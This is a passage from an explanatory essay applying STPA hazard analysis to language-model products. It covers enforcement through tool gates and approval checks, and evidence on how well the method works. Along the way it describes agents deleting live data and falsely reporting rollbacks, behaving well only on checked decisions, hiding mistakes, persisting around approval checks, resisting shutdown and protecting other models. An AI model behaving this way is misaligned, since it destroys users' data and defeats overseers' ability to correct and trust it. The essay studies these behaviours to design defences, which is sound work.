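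1. **The people's control algorithm.** Constraints may be missing or too vague, or people may act too slowly. They may depend on the AI too much to switch it off. They may also relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, when they have only been lucky.
2. **The people's process model.** They may misjudge the AI's abilities, its goals, or how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.
3. **The controlled process.** The AI may ignore commands, follow only some of them, or rank its goals differently from what its designers intended.
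4. **Actuators, sensors and delays.** An update may take effect too late, or reports about the AI may be incomplete or false.

The paper supplements the Handbook with tables that link these general causes to particular characteristics of AI, such as the breadth of its knowledge, its changes after updates or a capacity for deception. An analyst can use the tables to trace a hazard back to its possible causes, and someone designing safeguards or regulations can use them to see what a given characteristic might lead to.

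These tables explicitly include goals and deception, but often as things that people have misunderstood. For example, a developer wants a model to pursue one aim, but the training rewards a slightly different one and the tests don't reveal the difference. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the controller's process model, as they do when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well only then. An analyst can therefore include "the developer wrongly believes that the model will accept correction" in a scenario without first establishing the model's goals.

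The paper's worked example is a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, supervisors order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent has learned that this would overwhelm the human reviewers with false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The supervisors see only disobedience and force the change through, which makes a missed threat more likely. In another scenario, the agent predicts which of its decisions people will check and follows instructions only on those.

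Barrett and colleagues found their tables straightforward to apply to this example, but they had written both the tables and the example, and they didn't compare their approach with any other. The tables also focus on systems already in operation, so they would need to be extended somewhat to cover Anthropic's tests.

### The case for leaving intent out

Whatever led the retailer's agent to delete the 300 orders, the records are gone and SC-2 prohibits the deletion. Likewise, an analyst who examined Anthropic's tests in advance could have asked for a check on the internet connection without predicting whether the models would be confused, reckless or hostile. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so one remedy may prevent both.

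Claims about motive are also hard to verify. SaaStr wrote that the Replit agent "panicked", but its command log would look the same whether or not it had. Anthropic can read its models' reasoning and examine their internal activity, but could report only that it had seen no evidence of an independent goal. Most companies that use a model can examine much less. If they had to agree on a motive before acting, the dangerous permission might remain in place while they argued.

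One can accept all of this and still think that motive matters, because anyone who adds a safeguard is predicting that it will work. When an engineer puts an approval check on the delete command, whether the check works may depend on what the agent does next.

### Systems that adapt to a constraint

In a wargame by Walsh and colleagues, a defending team used STPA-SEC to protect a swarm of surveillance drones, while an attacking team with limited knowledge of the system used a modified form of the same method. The attackers devised 21 scenarios. The defenders had anticipated 10 of the 21, and 10 of the 21 succeeded at least partly. This was a single exercise, and at least one outcome would need a practical test to settle, but it suggests that wargaming can produce scenarios that defenders working through the fourth step alone would miss.

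An agent inside the system could find gaps in the same way. Suppose the retailer's agent attempts a wrongful deletion in one task out of 1,000, and the approval check misses 2 per cent of these attempts. If the agent stops whenever the check blocks it, a wrongful deletion gets through about once in 50,000 tasks. Now suppose that after each block the agent tries another route, up to 20 attempts in all, and that the check has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is

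1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so a wrongful deletion now happens about once in 3,000 tasks. The check is as good as before, but the agent's persistence has made the risk more than 16 times greater. If the agent learned something from each block, the risk would be higher still.

The calculation does not require a secret goal, because an agent that merely tries too hard to finish its assigned job would produce the same figures. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model could not reach its intended target and looked for alternatives, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic found all the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout. What matters here is whether the behaviour adapts to obstacles, which engineers can test by introducing some.

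Deception is a harder problem because it affects the feedback. Suppose the agency in the example from Barrett and colleagues checks one decision in 20 and finds almost no errors. A random sample is a fair guide to the other decisions if the agent's mistakes are honest, but it provides no evidence about them if the agent is deceptive and can tell which decisions people will check. The supervisors therefore need some idea of the agent's motives to judge how far they can rely on the sample.

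### Motives as hypotheses

The fourth step of STPA has room for motives. Leveson and Thomas note that people sometimes call a human controller's control algorithm decision-making, and that training, procedures and past experience may shape it. An analyst can also include goals in the control algorithm and beliefs in the process model. These are hypotheses that don't have to be proved first, and they are worth writing down if they lead to different predictions.

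The table gives three hypotheses about UCA-3, with what each predicts if a check blocks the agent's first attempt.

| Hypothesis | What the agent would probably do next |
|---|---|
| It takes real orders to be test records | Report the block, and leave the orders alone once the engineer explains |
| It gives too much weight to finishing the task | Look for another way to delete the same rows, and report this openly |
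| It is concealing an earlier mistake | Look for another way to remove the evidence, and report something else |

This arrangement keeps motive out of the hazard and the constraint but still lets the analyst use it to predict behaviour. However, the method gives less help with motives than the table might suggest. The factors that Leveson and Thomas list for people, such as distraction, confusion about modes and overreliance on automation, lead to mistakes by someone trying to do the job. Their security questions concern an adversary who tampers with a controller or its signals. Neither the factors nor the questions cover a controller that works against its own supervisors, so an analyst who relied on them might never think of concealment.

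STPA also works backwards from a list of unsafe control actions, but an adaptive agent may respond to a new constraint with an action not on the list. An agent blocked from deleting the orders, for example, might overwrite them. The analyst can repeat the third step after every change to the design, but it is hard to know when to stop.

The method also does not show how likely each hypothesis is. The table lists honest mistakes alongside deliberate concealment, although guarding against concealment may take far more resources. Employers have long experience of how often staff make mistakes and how often they steal. Nobody has a comparable record for a language model, and the developer would probably replace the model before anyone could compile one.

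The disagreement in 2025 over why some models did not comply with instructions to allow a shutdown is a good test of the approach. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in one such setting. It attributed the behaviour to ambiguity about which goal came first, and reported that the behaviour stopped once the prompt gave shutdown priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that clearer instructions changed the behaviour. However, models complied less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which ambiguity does not obviously explain.

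The DeepMind researchers changed the information given to the model and watched whether its action changed, which is how an analyst would separate a false belief from a bad rule. Their result is strong evidence that the clarity of the instructions mattered in that setting, but weaker evidence about motive. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one reader suggested that the model might treat avoiding shutdown as useful for many goals, but not useful enough to override an explicit order. Another thought that following instructions and trying to finish one task were enough to explain all of the behaviour.

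Those hypotheses predict different behaviour when the prompt doesn't stress the task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown. According to one of the researchers, the prompts did not emphasise completing a task. That is evidence against the simplest version of the task explanation, though protecting another model is not the same as self-protection.

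Under each of these explanations, the unsafe control action is the same, because the model continues when an authorised person has told it to stop. Stating clearly that shutdown takes priority is easy, and on this evidence it often helps. But if a shutdown command works only when the model complies, its control path runs through the model people are trying to stop.

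## Turning the analysis into constraints and enforcing them

An operator can make a shutdown command work without the model's cooperation by having the command switch off the software that runs the model's tool calls. For every other constraint, the analyst also has to decide whether to rely on the model's cooperation, and must first work out exactly what the constraint requires.

### Inverting an unsafe control action

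Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a *controller constraint*, which specifies what one controller must do or avoid. The conversion is nearly mechanical. "The autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off" becomes "the autobrake must not provide the brake command during a normal take-off". For an omission, "does not provide" becomes "must provide". If timing matters, the constraint includes a limit, such as "within TBD seconds after touchdown", where TBD (to be determined) is a number the engineers still have to supply.

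The same conversion gives one constraint for each example:

- C-1: The assistant must not agree with a false claim when the user has said he will act on it [UCA-1].
- C-3: The agent must not issue a delete command when no approval covers the records or a freeze is in force [UCA-3].

C-3 includes the freeze because the context table showed that the original UCA-3 had left it out.

SC-1 and SC-2 apply to the whole system, while C-1 and C-3 each name the controller responsible. But an agent that mistakes real orders for test records will break C-3 without detecting it. The loss scenarios show what else the system needs.

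Leveson and Thomas write constraints with "must" and requirements with "shall". A requirement states a goal, and a constraint limits how the system may pursue it. The distinction helps engineers make trade-offs. In example B, the goal is to clear out old test records. The retailer might accept a slower clear-out, but not one that breaks C-3.

### A requirement for the coding agent

Each cause in the scenarios for UCA-3 suggests an addition to the design.

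| Cause | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| "Old test records" has more than one meaning | An approval shall list record numbers |
| Sales staff labelled real orders "test" | The approval screen shall show any payment linked to a record |
| A queue holds the command until the release has ended | The system shall check the approval at the moment of deletion |
| The agent suspects that some orders are real and deletes them anyway | The agent shall request deletions from a separate program, and shall have no right to delete or overwrite records itself |
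| The agent's summary repeats its own mistake | The database shall send its log directly to the engineer |

The separate program can then enforce most of C-3:

- R-3: The deletion program shall delete a record only if a current approval lists its number and no freeze is in force at that moment. If any record in a request fails this check, the program shall delete none of them and shall notify the engineer [C-3].

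Testers can check R-3 on a copy of the database by sending requests that cover all four combinations of approval and freeze. They would also send a request with one unlisted record among 3,700 listed ones, and start a freeze while another request is in the queue. The program passes only if it never deletes a record it should have kept. No language model is involved in these tests, so a model's persona and motives can't affect the result.

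R-3 alone would not have saved the 300 real orders. If the engineer had approved a list of 4,000 numbers that included them, the program would still have deleted them. This would not have counted as H-2, because she had released the records, but the company would still have suffered the loss. The payment column on the approval screen protects against this only if she reads it. A stricter design would make the program refuse to delete any record with a payment until a second person approves the deletion.

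### A requirement for the chat assistant

C-1 is harder to test because it contains the word "false". Testers can check a reply against a claim they already know to be false, but the product will receive claims that nobody has checked. The analyst can instead use a condition visible in the conversation, such as the lack of any full record of the rule's results.

In the loss scenario for UCA-1, the saved note omitted how little evidence there was, and the user had stopped mentioning his losing trades. These causes lead to two requirements:

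- R-1a: The memory shall store, with any claim it saves, who made the claim and what evidence they gave [C-1].
- R-1b: When a user writes that he is about to invest on the basis of a rule, and the conversation contains no full record of its results, the assistant shall tell him that the rule is untested and ask about losing trades. It shall not endorse the plan [C-1].

To test R-1b, testers could write long conversations like the one in example A, with the misleading note, the request for a positive tone and the old role-play, and have raters judge the assistant's reply to the message about Monday. Since replies vary, the requirement needs a maximum failure rate. Suppose the operator sets it at 1 per cent. An assistant that failed exactly that often would get through 300 independent conversations without a failure with a probability of

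0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 300 clean results would support the claim with about 95 per cent confidence. The claim would cover only conversations like the ones in the test.

R-1b also covers less than C-1. An assistant could pass every test and still agree with a user who thinks he can safely stop taking his heart medication. The analyst would need to write a separate requirement for medical decisions, and probably others for legal and family matters.

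### Where to enforce a constraint

A developer or an operator can enforce a constraint in several places, and often in more than one.

| Place | What it guarantees | What it only makes likely | How people would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing about a particular reply | The model asks before deleting, or questions an untested claim | Repeated tests, samples of conversations, complaints |
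| System prompt | At most, that the model receives the instruction | The model follows it | Somebody compares the logs with the instruction |
| Scaffold and tool permissions | A forbidden call does not run, provided the rule and the code are right and no other route exists | The rule matches what the owner wants | The software records blocked calls at once, but a call it wrongly allows looks like a success |
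| Interface design | Certain information appears, or a person has to take a certain step | The person reads and understands it | Approvals within a second, or requests to undo an action |
| The organisation's procedures | Very little, unless software enforces them | Staff review logs, test backups and follow up complaints | Audits, overdue reviews, incident reports |

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request, and recommends hard mechanisms wherever the policy is definite enough to support them. In one experiment of 4,000 trials in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), how often models called a tool that deletes all files depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 never called it in 800 trials, while o4-mini's rate started at 96 per cent and fell mainly when the researchers used new prompts. The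 experiment can't show how much a stricter system prompt helps, because the user's request changed at the same time. By the calculation used for R-1b, Claude Sonnet 5's 800 trials without a failure rule out only rates above roughly 0.4 per cent.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a better model may break a rule less often, whereas a deterministic gate in software outside the model blocks a known forbidden step whenever the gate fires. Blocking the step can also help the agent finish its task, because a forbidden change may corrupt data the task depends on. The paper considers a silent violation more dangerous than an error message, because nothing in the transcript prompts the agent to correct itself.

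Checks can also fail. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that *fails closed*, meaning it blocks the agent's actions if the checking software hits an error. This is usually the cautious choice, but if the check crashes halfway through a data migration, blocking the remaining commands leaves the orders split between two tables (UCA-4). The retailer should probably check the whole migration before it starts, or have the database reverse an unfinished one.

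In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft braking example, the anti-skid function prevents skids by releasing the brakes, and it detects a skid partly from slow wheel rotation. Wheels also turn slowly when an aircraft taxis, so the function could release the brakes at the wrong time. The analysis adds a constraint that forbids this. A safeguard that can block or change a command therefore needs its own table of unsafe control actions.

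Interfaces and procedures matter most where software can't make the decision, as with the engineer's approval of the list. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them. Leveson and Thomas criticise companies that find a design flaw late and then expect operators to detect and fix the resulting problems. They cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions while they are still developing the concept. Giving the coding agent direct access to the live database is one such decision. It is easy to change on a diagram, but may be hard to change once other programs rely on it.

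### Why software can enforce most of H-2 but not H-1

*Reason Less, Verify More* concludes that gates help only under certain conditions, one of which is that the system's state determines whether an action breaks the policy.

H-2 largely meets this condition. The approved list and the freeze are stored facts, and every change to the data goes through the database. If the retailer puts its check there, the check works the same way whether the agent is confused, reckless or hiding something. It has to cover every command that changes data, including those that overwrite it. The check can't cover the engineer's judgement when she approves the list, so some of the risk remains.

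H-1 has no equivalent checkpoint. The user's belief can change as soon as he reads the reply. A filter could hold the reply back, but it would have to determine whether the trading rule works and whether he is about to act on it, which would require information about the currency market and his plans. A second language model could estimate both from the conversation, but it would have only the same one-sided account as the first.

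Blocking is also a poor default for H-1. Blocking a deletion leaves the data unchanged, but a user who gets no answer about his trading rule still believes in it and may go ahead on Monday.

Research on tool gates therefore helps mostly with H-2. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates for tool calls and checks the gates without running them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* moves rules out of the prompt and into Cedar, a policy language, so that an attacker can't override them through prompting. In field tests, formal enforcement also caused friction, so a policy has to constrain the agent while still letting it work. Neither kind of gate could check whether a trading rule works.

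Ordinary software can still reduce the opportunities for H-1. The scaffold can reject a saved claim if its evidence field is empty, although it can't judge the quality of the evidence. It can show the user his saved notes and keep role-play notes out of later sessions. If the assistant could place trades itself, a gate could impose a waiting period. In example A, however, the user moves the money through his own bank, so the operator has to rely on training, prompts and tests to influence whether the model endorses his plan.

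### From hazards to enforceable rules

Christian Kästner's group at Carnegie Mellon University has worked on both analysing hazards and enforcing the resulting constraints. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 position paper by Yining Hong, Christopher Timperley and Kästner, argues that developers of products with machine learning components should analyse hazards before release, and proposes using language models to make this analysis easier.

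A language model can easily produce long lists of hazards, but somebody has to decide which ones deserve a constraint. The paper illustrates the process with a running example but doesn't evaluate it, leaving open whether the resulting controllers would make a product safer or whether an experienced analyst would have found the important hazards faster.

The group's later paper, by Doshi and colleagues, goes further towards enforcement. Its calendar agent has tools to list events, change them and send email. The researchers derive two requirements from the losses that stakeholders fear: the agent's emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about any change.

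"Private information" still calls for judgement, so they refine the requirements into specifications that software can check. Roughly, these are:

- **SPEC1:** An event's details are private to everyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must leave out whatever is private to its recipient.
- **SPEC2:** After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

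SPEC1 constrains where data can flow, and SPEC2 constrains the order of tool calls. SPEC1 no longer depends on a model recognising that a medical appointment is sensitive, because it needs only the list of attendees. But it also protects details that nobody minds sharing, unless the user confirms that they can be shared.

An independent program would enforce the specifications by inspecting each tool call before it runs and applying four kinds of rule. A *blocklist* forbids some data flows, such as private data going into an email. A *mustlist* requires others, such as a notice after a change. An *allowlist* lets safe actions run without asking the user, and the remaining doubtful cases go to the user for *confirmation*.

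These rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a conservative option, blocking all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so it could move a meeting and then be unable to tell anyone, which breaks SPEC2. Their more flexible option avoids this by hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

The checks also need labels on data and tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that currently provides only minimal, optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. If a label marks data as possibly personal, the program can ask the user.

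Their only evaluation used a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and ordinary tasks such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants could still be completed. This shows that the rules work together in the model if the labels are right. No language model wrote any emails, and no users took part. The researchers leave to future work the program that would intercept real tool calls, and tests of how many risky interactions the process covers and how tiring users find the confirmations.

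The assumption that every label is correct is hard to meet. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold for each written rule or label, while the safety of the whole may depend on all of them being right. If a company labels 50 tools and has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic rule can still be wrong. It recommends checking that tests exercise every rule, having other people write scenarios, and running *mutation tests*, in which engineers alter a rule to see whether their tests catch the change.

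### Safeguards that depend on engineers

Some uses of language models leave most of the enforcement to people. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems applied STPA to engineers' use of language models in safety-critical work. A wrong answer can cause harm there if it ends up in a design that an engineer approves. They identified risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it, and proposed training for engineers and practices for validating the tool's output. They write that more empirical research is needed to assess how well these measures work in practice.

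Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* argues that free-form prompting gives inconsistently structured answers that engineers can't easily trace back to their inputs or review systematically. As a more concrete form of validation, the institute is developing an assistant that breaks hazard identification into a fixed workflow, with points where an engineer reviews the results.

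A fixed workflow makes review easier, but reviewers can still miss mistakes, and some mistakes may not be visible in the output. For example, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists the case in which somebody tampers with the description of the system that the model is analysing, so the model produces a consistent report on the wrong system. Researchers could test both measures that Zafar and colleagues propose by planting known errors in draft analyses and in the system descriptions behind them, then counting how many errors engineers find with and without the training.

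## How well the method works on language models

Leveson and Thomas claim at the start of their handbook that STPA has been compared many times with fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and other established methods, and that every time it found all the causes the older methods found and many more. The extra causes often involved software, or no failure of any part. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found the cause. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

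The blind tests are the most interesting part because they rule out hindsight, but the handbook gives no details of them. A footnote cites presentations at MIT's workshops on the method, and Leveson and Thomas explain in the preface that they left out references because the book is a practical guide. One of STPA's developers also co-wrote a later assessment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). This isn't surprising, since a new method's developers usually know it best, but it makes comparisons by other people more valuable.

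### An experiment with students

Leveson and her colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety assessment process in a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, and concluded that STPA identified hazards the recommended process omitted. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) cite this study in their review of earlier work in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They found no controlled experiment that compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees, so they ran one at the University of Stuttgart.

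Twenty-one students were randomly assigned to three groups of seven. Most were master's students with some background in embedded software and little experience of safety analysis. Each group analysed the controls for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each, so that every method was applied to every system once. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. At the end, each group merged its members' findings into one list of software safety requirements.

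| Average per analysis | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The types in the second row are categories such as a missing input or a wrong output.

These results support the claim that STPA finds more but contradict the claim that it is quicker, at least for beginners. However, the students listed roughly 10 per cent more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA, and about 45 per cent more than with fault trees. They used nearly all of their two hours with STPA, so they may not have finished.

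The first row doesn't show whether STPA found everything the other methods found. Its shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement counted twice if two methods produced it, so the figures don't reveal any overlap. The second row is less favourable to the handbook's claim, because STPA produced, on average, 70 per cent of the types that at least one method produced. Some of the missing types may not have applied to the system in question, but the figure makes it hard to conclude that STPA found everything the other methods did.

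The experiment was also small, with each average based on three merged lists. The participants were students with a few hours' training, who may do better or worse with a method than engineers who have used it for years. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements and sorted them by type, but didn't test whether any requirement would have prevented an accident. They weren't quite neutral either, since a member of their research group was developing software to support STPA. Still, their study had a comparison group, which the reports from industry lack.

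### Google's pilot and later results

Google has published several accounts of using STPA on its own software. Two engineers worked part-time on the pilot for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 report by Tim Falzone and John Thomas, who concluded that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

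That number depends on the assumption that the engineers would have recognised the warning as important, put it ahead of other work and fixed the defect properly. No second pair of engineers studied the same system with another method, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from STPA and how much from five months of close attention.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, report that later analyses took weeks of engineers' time each and found hundreds of scenarios before they could cause an outage. The article illustrates the method with an outage from 2021. A program at Google reduces a service's allowance of computing resources if the service consistently uses less. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was much too low, and it calculated a new allowance far below what the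 service needed. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object, but it didn't notify anyone, and a significant outage followed.

The program had made the right decision for the figure it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that engineers had focused heavily on how it adjusted allowances but understood less about where its information came from. The two have since seen the same imbalance in many other systems.

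*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw that Google's engineers found before it caused an incident. Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from an outside supplier. The software compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the changes to the map. If it sends a closure for 25th Street that never takes effect, and the street is still on the next list, the software finds no change and never resends the closure. The map keeps showing the closed road as open. Every component works as its designers intended, but the software gets no feedback from the map.

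Klein and colleagues estimate that using STPA here took 26 hours of engineers' work, compared with months if the flaws had been found later, though they call this kind of comparison coarse.

The Maps case is more convincing than a count of incidents avoided because readers can check its reasoning without trusting any statistics. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, claims that the method has prevented major incidents and saved countless hours of engineering, but it is hard to verify that an incident was prevented. All of these accounts come from people who use or teach STPA at Google, and companies rarely write articles about analyses that found nothing.

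### From outages to language models

Much of a language model product is ordinary software, and Google's results probably carry over to that part. The Maps flaw has a close counterpart in example B. Suppose the coding agent removes customers' addresses from a shared folder every night, and decides what is left to do by comparing today's list with its notes from yesterday. If one removal fails without an error message, the notes will still list it as done, and the address will stay where contractors can read it (H-3). An analyst could find this by asking how the agent checks what is actually in the folder, without understanding how the model works.

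The results apply less well to the text a model writes. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus explains that STPA narrows the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because the scenarios identify the lines that could cause an outage. An analyst may correctly suspect that the saved note leads the assistant in example A to endorse the trading rule, but if part of the cause lies in the model's training, the analyst can't correct it by changing a line of code.

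Google can also tell when a service is down, and its engineers write up their outages, so they can check an analysis against those records. The operator of a chat assistant has no comparable record for H-1, because the loss happens in a bank account the operator can't see, perhaps weeks after the conversation. Even a very good analysis of example A might therefore never support a claim like "this would have prevented four major incidents".

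PHASE and the catalogue of causes of lost control don't fill the gap, since neither included a comparison. A blind test like those Leveson and Thomas describe would be possible. Two teams could receive a description of Replit's coding platform as it was before July 2025 and spend the same number of hours analysing it, one with STPA and the other with FMEA. The organisers would then check whether each team had predicted the deletion of the live database and the false message that a rollback was impossible. The main difficulty would be finding analysts who hadn't heard about the case.

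### What practitioners expected

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews took place between June and August 2022 and mostly lasted about an hour. The researchers explained FMEA and STPA and asked how each might fit into the interviewees' work.

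The interviewees liked the structure that both methods offered. Many appreciated that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they could lose, and that it places a model within a larger decision process. But some wondered how either method would work for systems, such as language models, that have no defined application or a great many. They also thought it would be difficult to draw a control structure for a model itself. One researcher said it was very hard to get people in machine learning to write down a model of their entire system.

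Several interviewees doubted that their companies would adopt such methods. A product manager said the methods were so far from engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Interviewees reasonably wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they explored it further, but the interviews could not provide it. Rismani and colleagues collected first impressions from people who had just heard about the method, and there wasn't enough time to discuss the fourth step properly. Four of the seven researchers were affiliated with Google. An earlier study they cite, based on interviews with eight participants, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems.

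The doubt about whether STPA works without a defined application is easier to answer for a product than for a model. A furniture retailer's coding agent has a defined application, even though the model inside it has thousands. The doubt remains for a general chat assistant, where analysts have to choose a few uses and accept that they will miss others.

### Different analysts, different results

Two competent analysts can draw different control structures for the same product, as with the user and the assistant in example A, and so list different unsafe control actions. Holthaus reports that choosing the right level of detail for the controllers was a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. The participants got a solid start, but he writes that people also need time, practice and expert guidance.

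Google has experts in STPA. According to the conference programme for the talk by Klein and colleagues, Barroso had spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of the company's systems. A company trying STPA for the first time will probably get weaker results than Google reports.

Mylius responds to the criticism that STPA is subjective by arguing that expert judgement may be the best guide available, because data about risks from the most advanced AI are scarce and the possible harm is severe. He adds that statistical methods can fail for unprecedented events. This is a good defence of judgement against statistics, but it doesn't show that STPA is better than an unstructured workshop, which also relies on judgement.

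A better defence of STPA is that it records the analyst's choices. If an analyst draws the user above the assistant, a colleague can see this on the diagram and object, whereas a workshop that never discussed the matter leaves no record of it to challenge. Two analysts may still disagree, but they can use the record to find where their analyses differ.

### Lists that may be incomplete

An STPA of a language model is best described as accurate but "not exhaustive", because nobody can list every command that an assistant might issue in free text. That description comes from *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation about a small analysis of a training programme, which applies it to a low-cost STPA. Klein and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss.

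Mylius argues that a systematic method is necessary for high confidence that no significant risk has been missed. That is plausible, but using such a method isn't sufficient for that confidence.

Two teams can at least estimate how much they are missing, using a technique that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 40 loss scenarios for the retailer's coding agent. A second team, which hasn't seen the first list, finds 30, and 20 of these are also on the first list. The second team has therefore found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all the scenarios there are, the total is

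40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different scenarios, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. The second assumption is optimistic, because some kinds of scenario, such as an agent that hides its own mistakes, may be so unfamiliar that neither team would think of them. The overlap between the lists cannot reveal these scenarios, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. But a small overlap would clearly show that neither team had finished. If only five scenarios had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 240.

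### Hypotheses without rates

An engineer with 50 scenarios and time to deal with only ten has to choose among them, but STPA doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) appears to be better for setting priorities, because analysts score each failure out of ten for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to get a priority number.

Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random, so likelihoods don't suit either. FMEA's priority number can also obscure the difference between severe failures and likely ones. If the detection scores match, a failure with 10 for severity and 2 for likelihood gets the same number as one with 2 for severity and 10 for likelihood, although most people would rather have the second. The likelihood score may be a guess, and one researcher Rismani and colleagues interviewed said of ethical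 and social concerns that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but they don't help the engineer choose which scenarios to address first. Ranking the losses helps a little, since a scenario that leads to someone's death should come before one that leads to a lost sofa order. But scenarios with equally ranked losses get the same priority, even if one will happen next week and another may never happen.

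A loss scenario is a hypothesis about how harm could occur. Finding out how often it does occur takes a separate measurement. The retailer, for example, needs only one database query to count the records labelled "test" that have a payment attached. Measuring how often the assistant endorses an untested trading rule takes more work, but the analysis has already specified what the test conversations should contain.

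Other scenarios are hard to measure. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour will be too low, and the engineer may have to address the scenario based on the possible loss alone.

### New versions of the model

Developers often update their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a product team that spends months on a hazard analysis may finish after the supplier has replaced the model.

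Mylius answers that many parts of an analysis can be reused, and that a diagram of the control structure helps show which control actions a change affects. This answer fits the coding agent fairly well. The losses, the hazards and the rule that the deletion program enforces (R-3) stay the same whichever model sends the requests. The analyst mainly has to revisit the scenarios that depend on how the model makes decisions or interprets its instructions.

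A new version can also change the diagram. Suppose the old agent could only send database commands, and the new one can also operate a web browser. It may be able to alter orders through the shop's administration pages, where the retailer never installed a check, and repeating the old tests would not reveal this.

More of the analysis goes out of date in example A when the model changes, because nearly every safeguard against H-1 depends on how the model replies. The requirement that the assistant question an untested rule (R-1b) would still apply, but the operator would have to repeat the 300 clean test conversations after each update, so it makes sense to automate them from the start.

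### What an analysis costs

The published figures for effort vary widely.

| Analysis | Effort |
|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months |
| Later analyses of complex Google systems | Weeks of engineers' time each |
| Road closures in Google Maps | 26 hours of engineers' time |
| A training programme on generative AI | Three people, about an hour a week for four months (50 hours in total) |

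None of these is expensive for a company that trains language models, and Mylius points out that an analyst can start with the most serious loss and stop there if the results are disappointing. He also argues that the effort should be proportionate to the harm it might prevent. For the furniture retailer, 50 hours might be a reasonable amount of time to spend on protecting its order records, though a small business would hesitate to spend that long.

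The hours in the table leave out the effort of learning the method, which may matter more. Holthaus writes that Google's engineers found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but couldn't see how they applied to pure software, so the company had to develop its own course. The first three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most workshop attendees enjoyed the training but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Google has continued the training, and in March 2026 Klein, Barroso and Holthaus were still teaching the method to other companies' engineers (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026).

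Mylius expects someone who already works in system safety to become adequately familiar with STPA within a few weeks. That seems compatible with Google's experience, since its workshops were for software engineers, most of whom had no background in system safety.

### Language models as analysts

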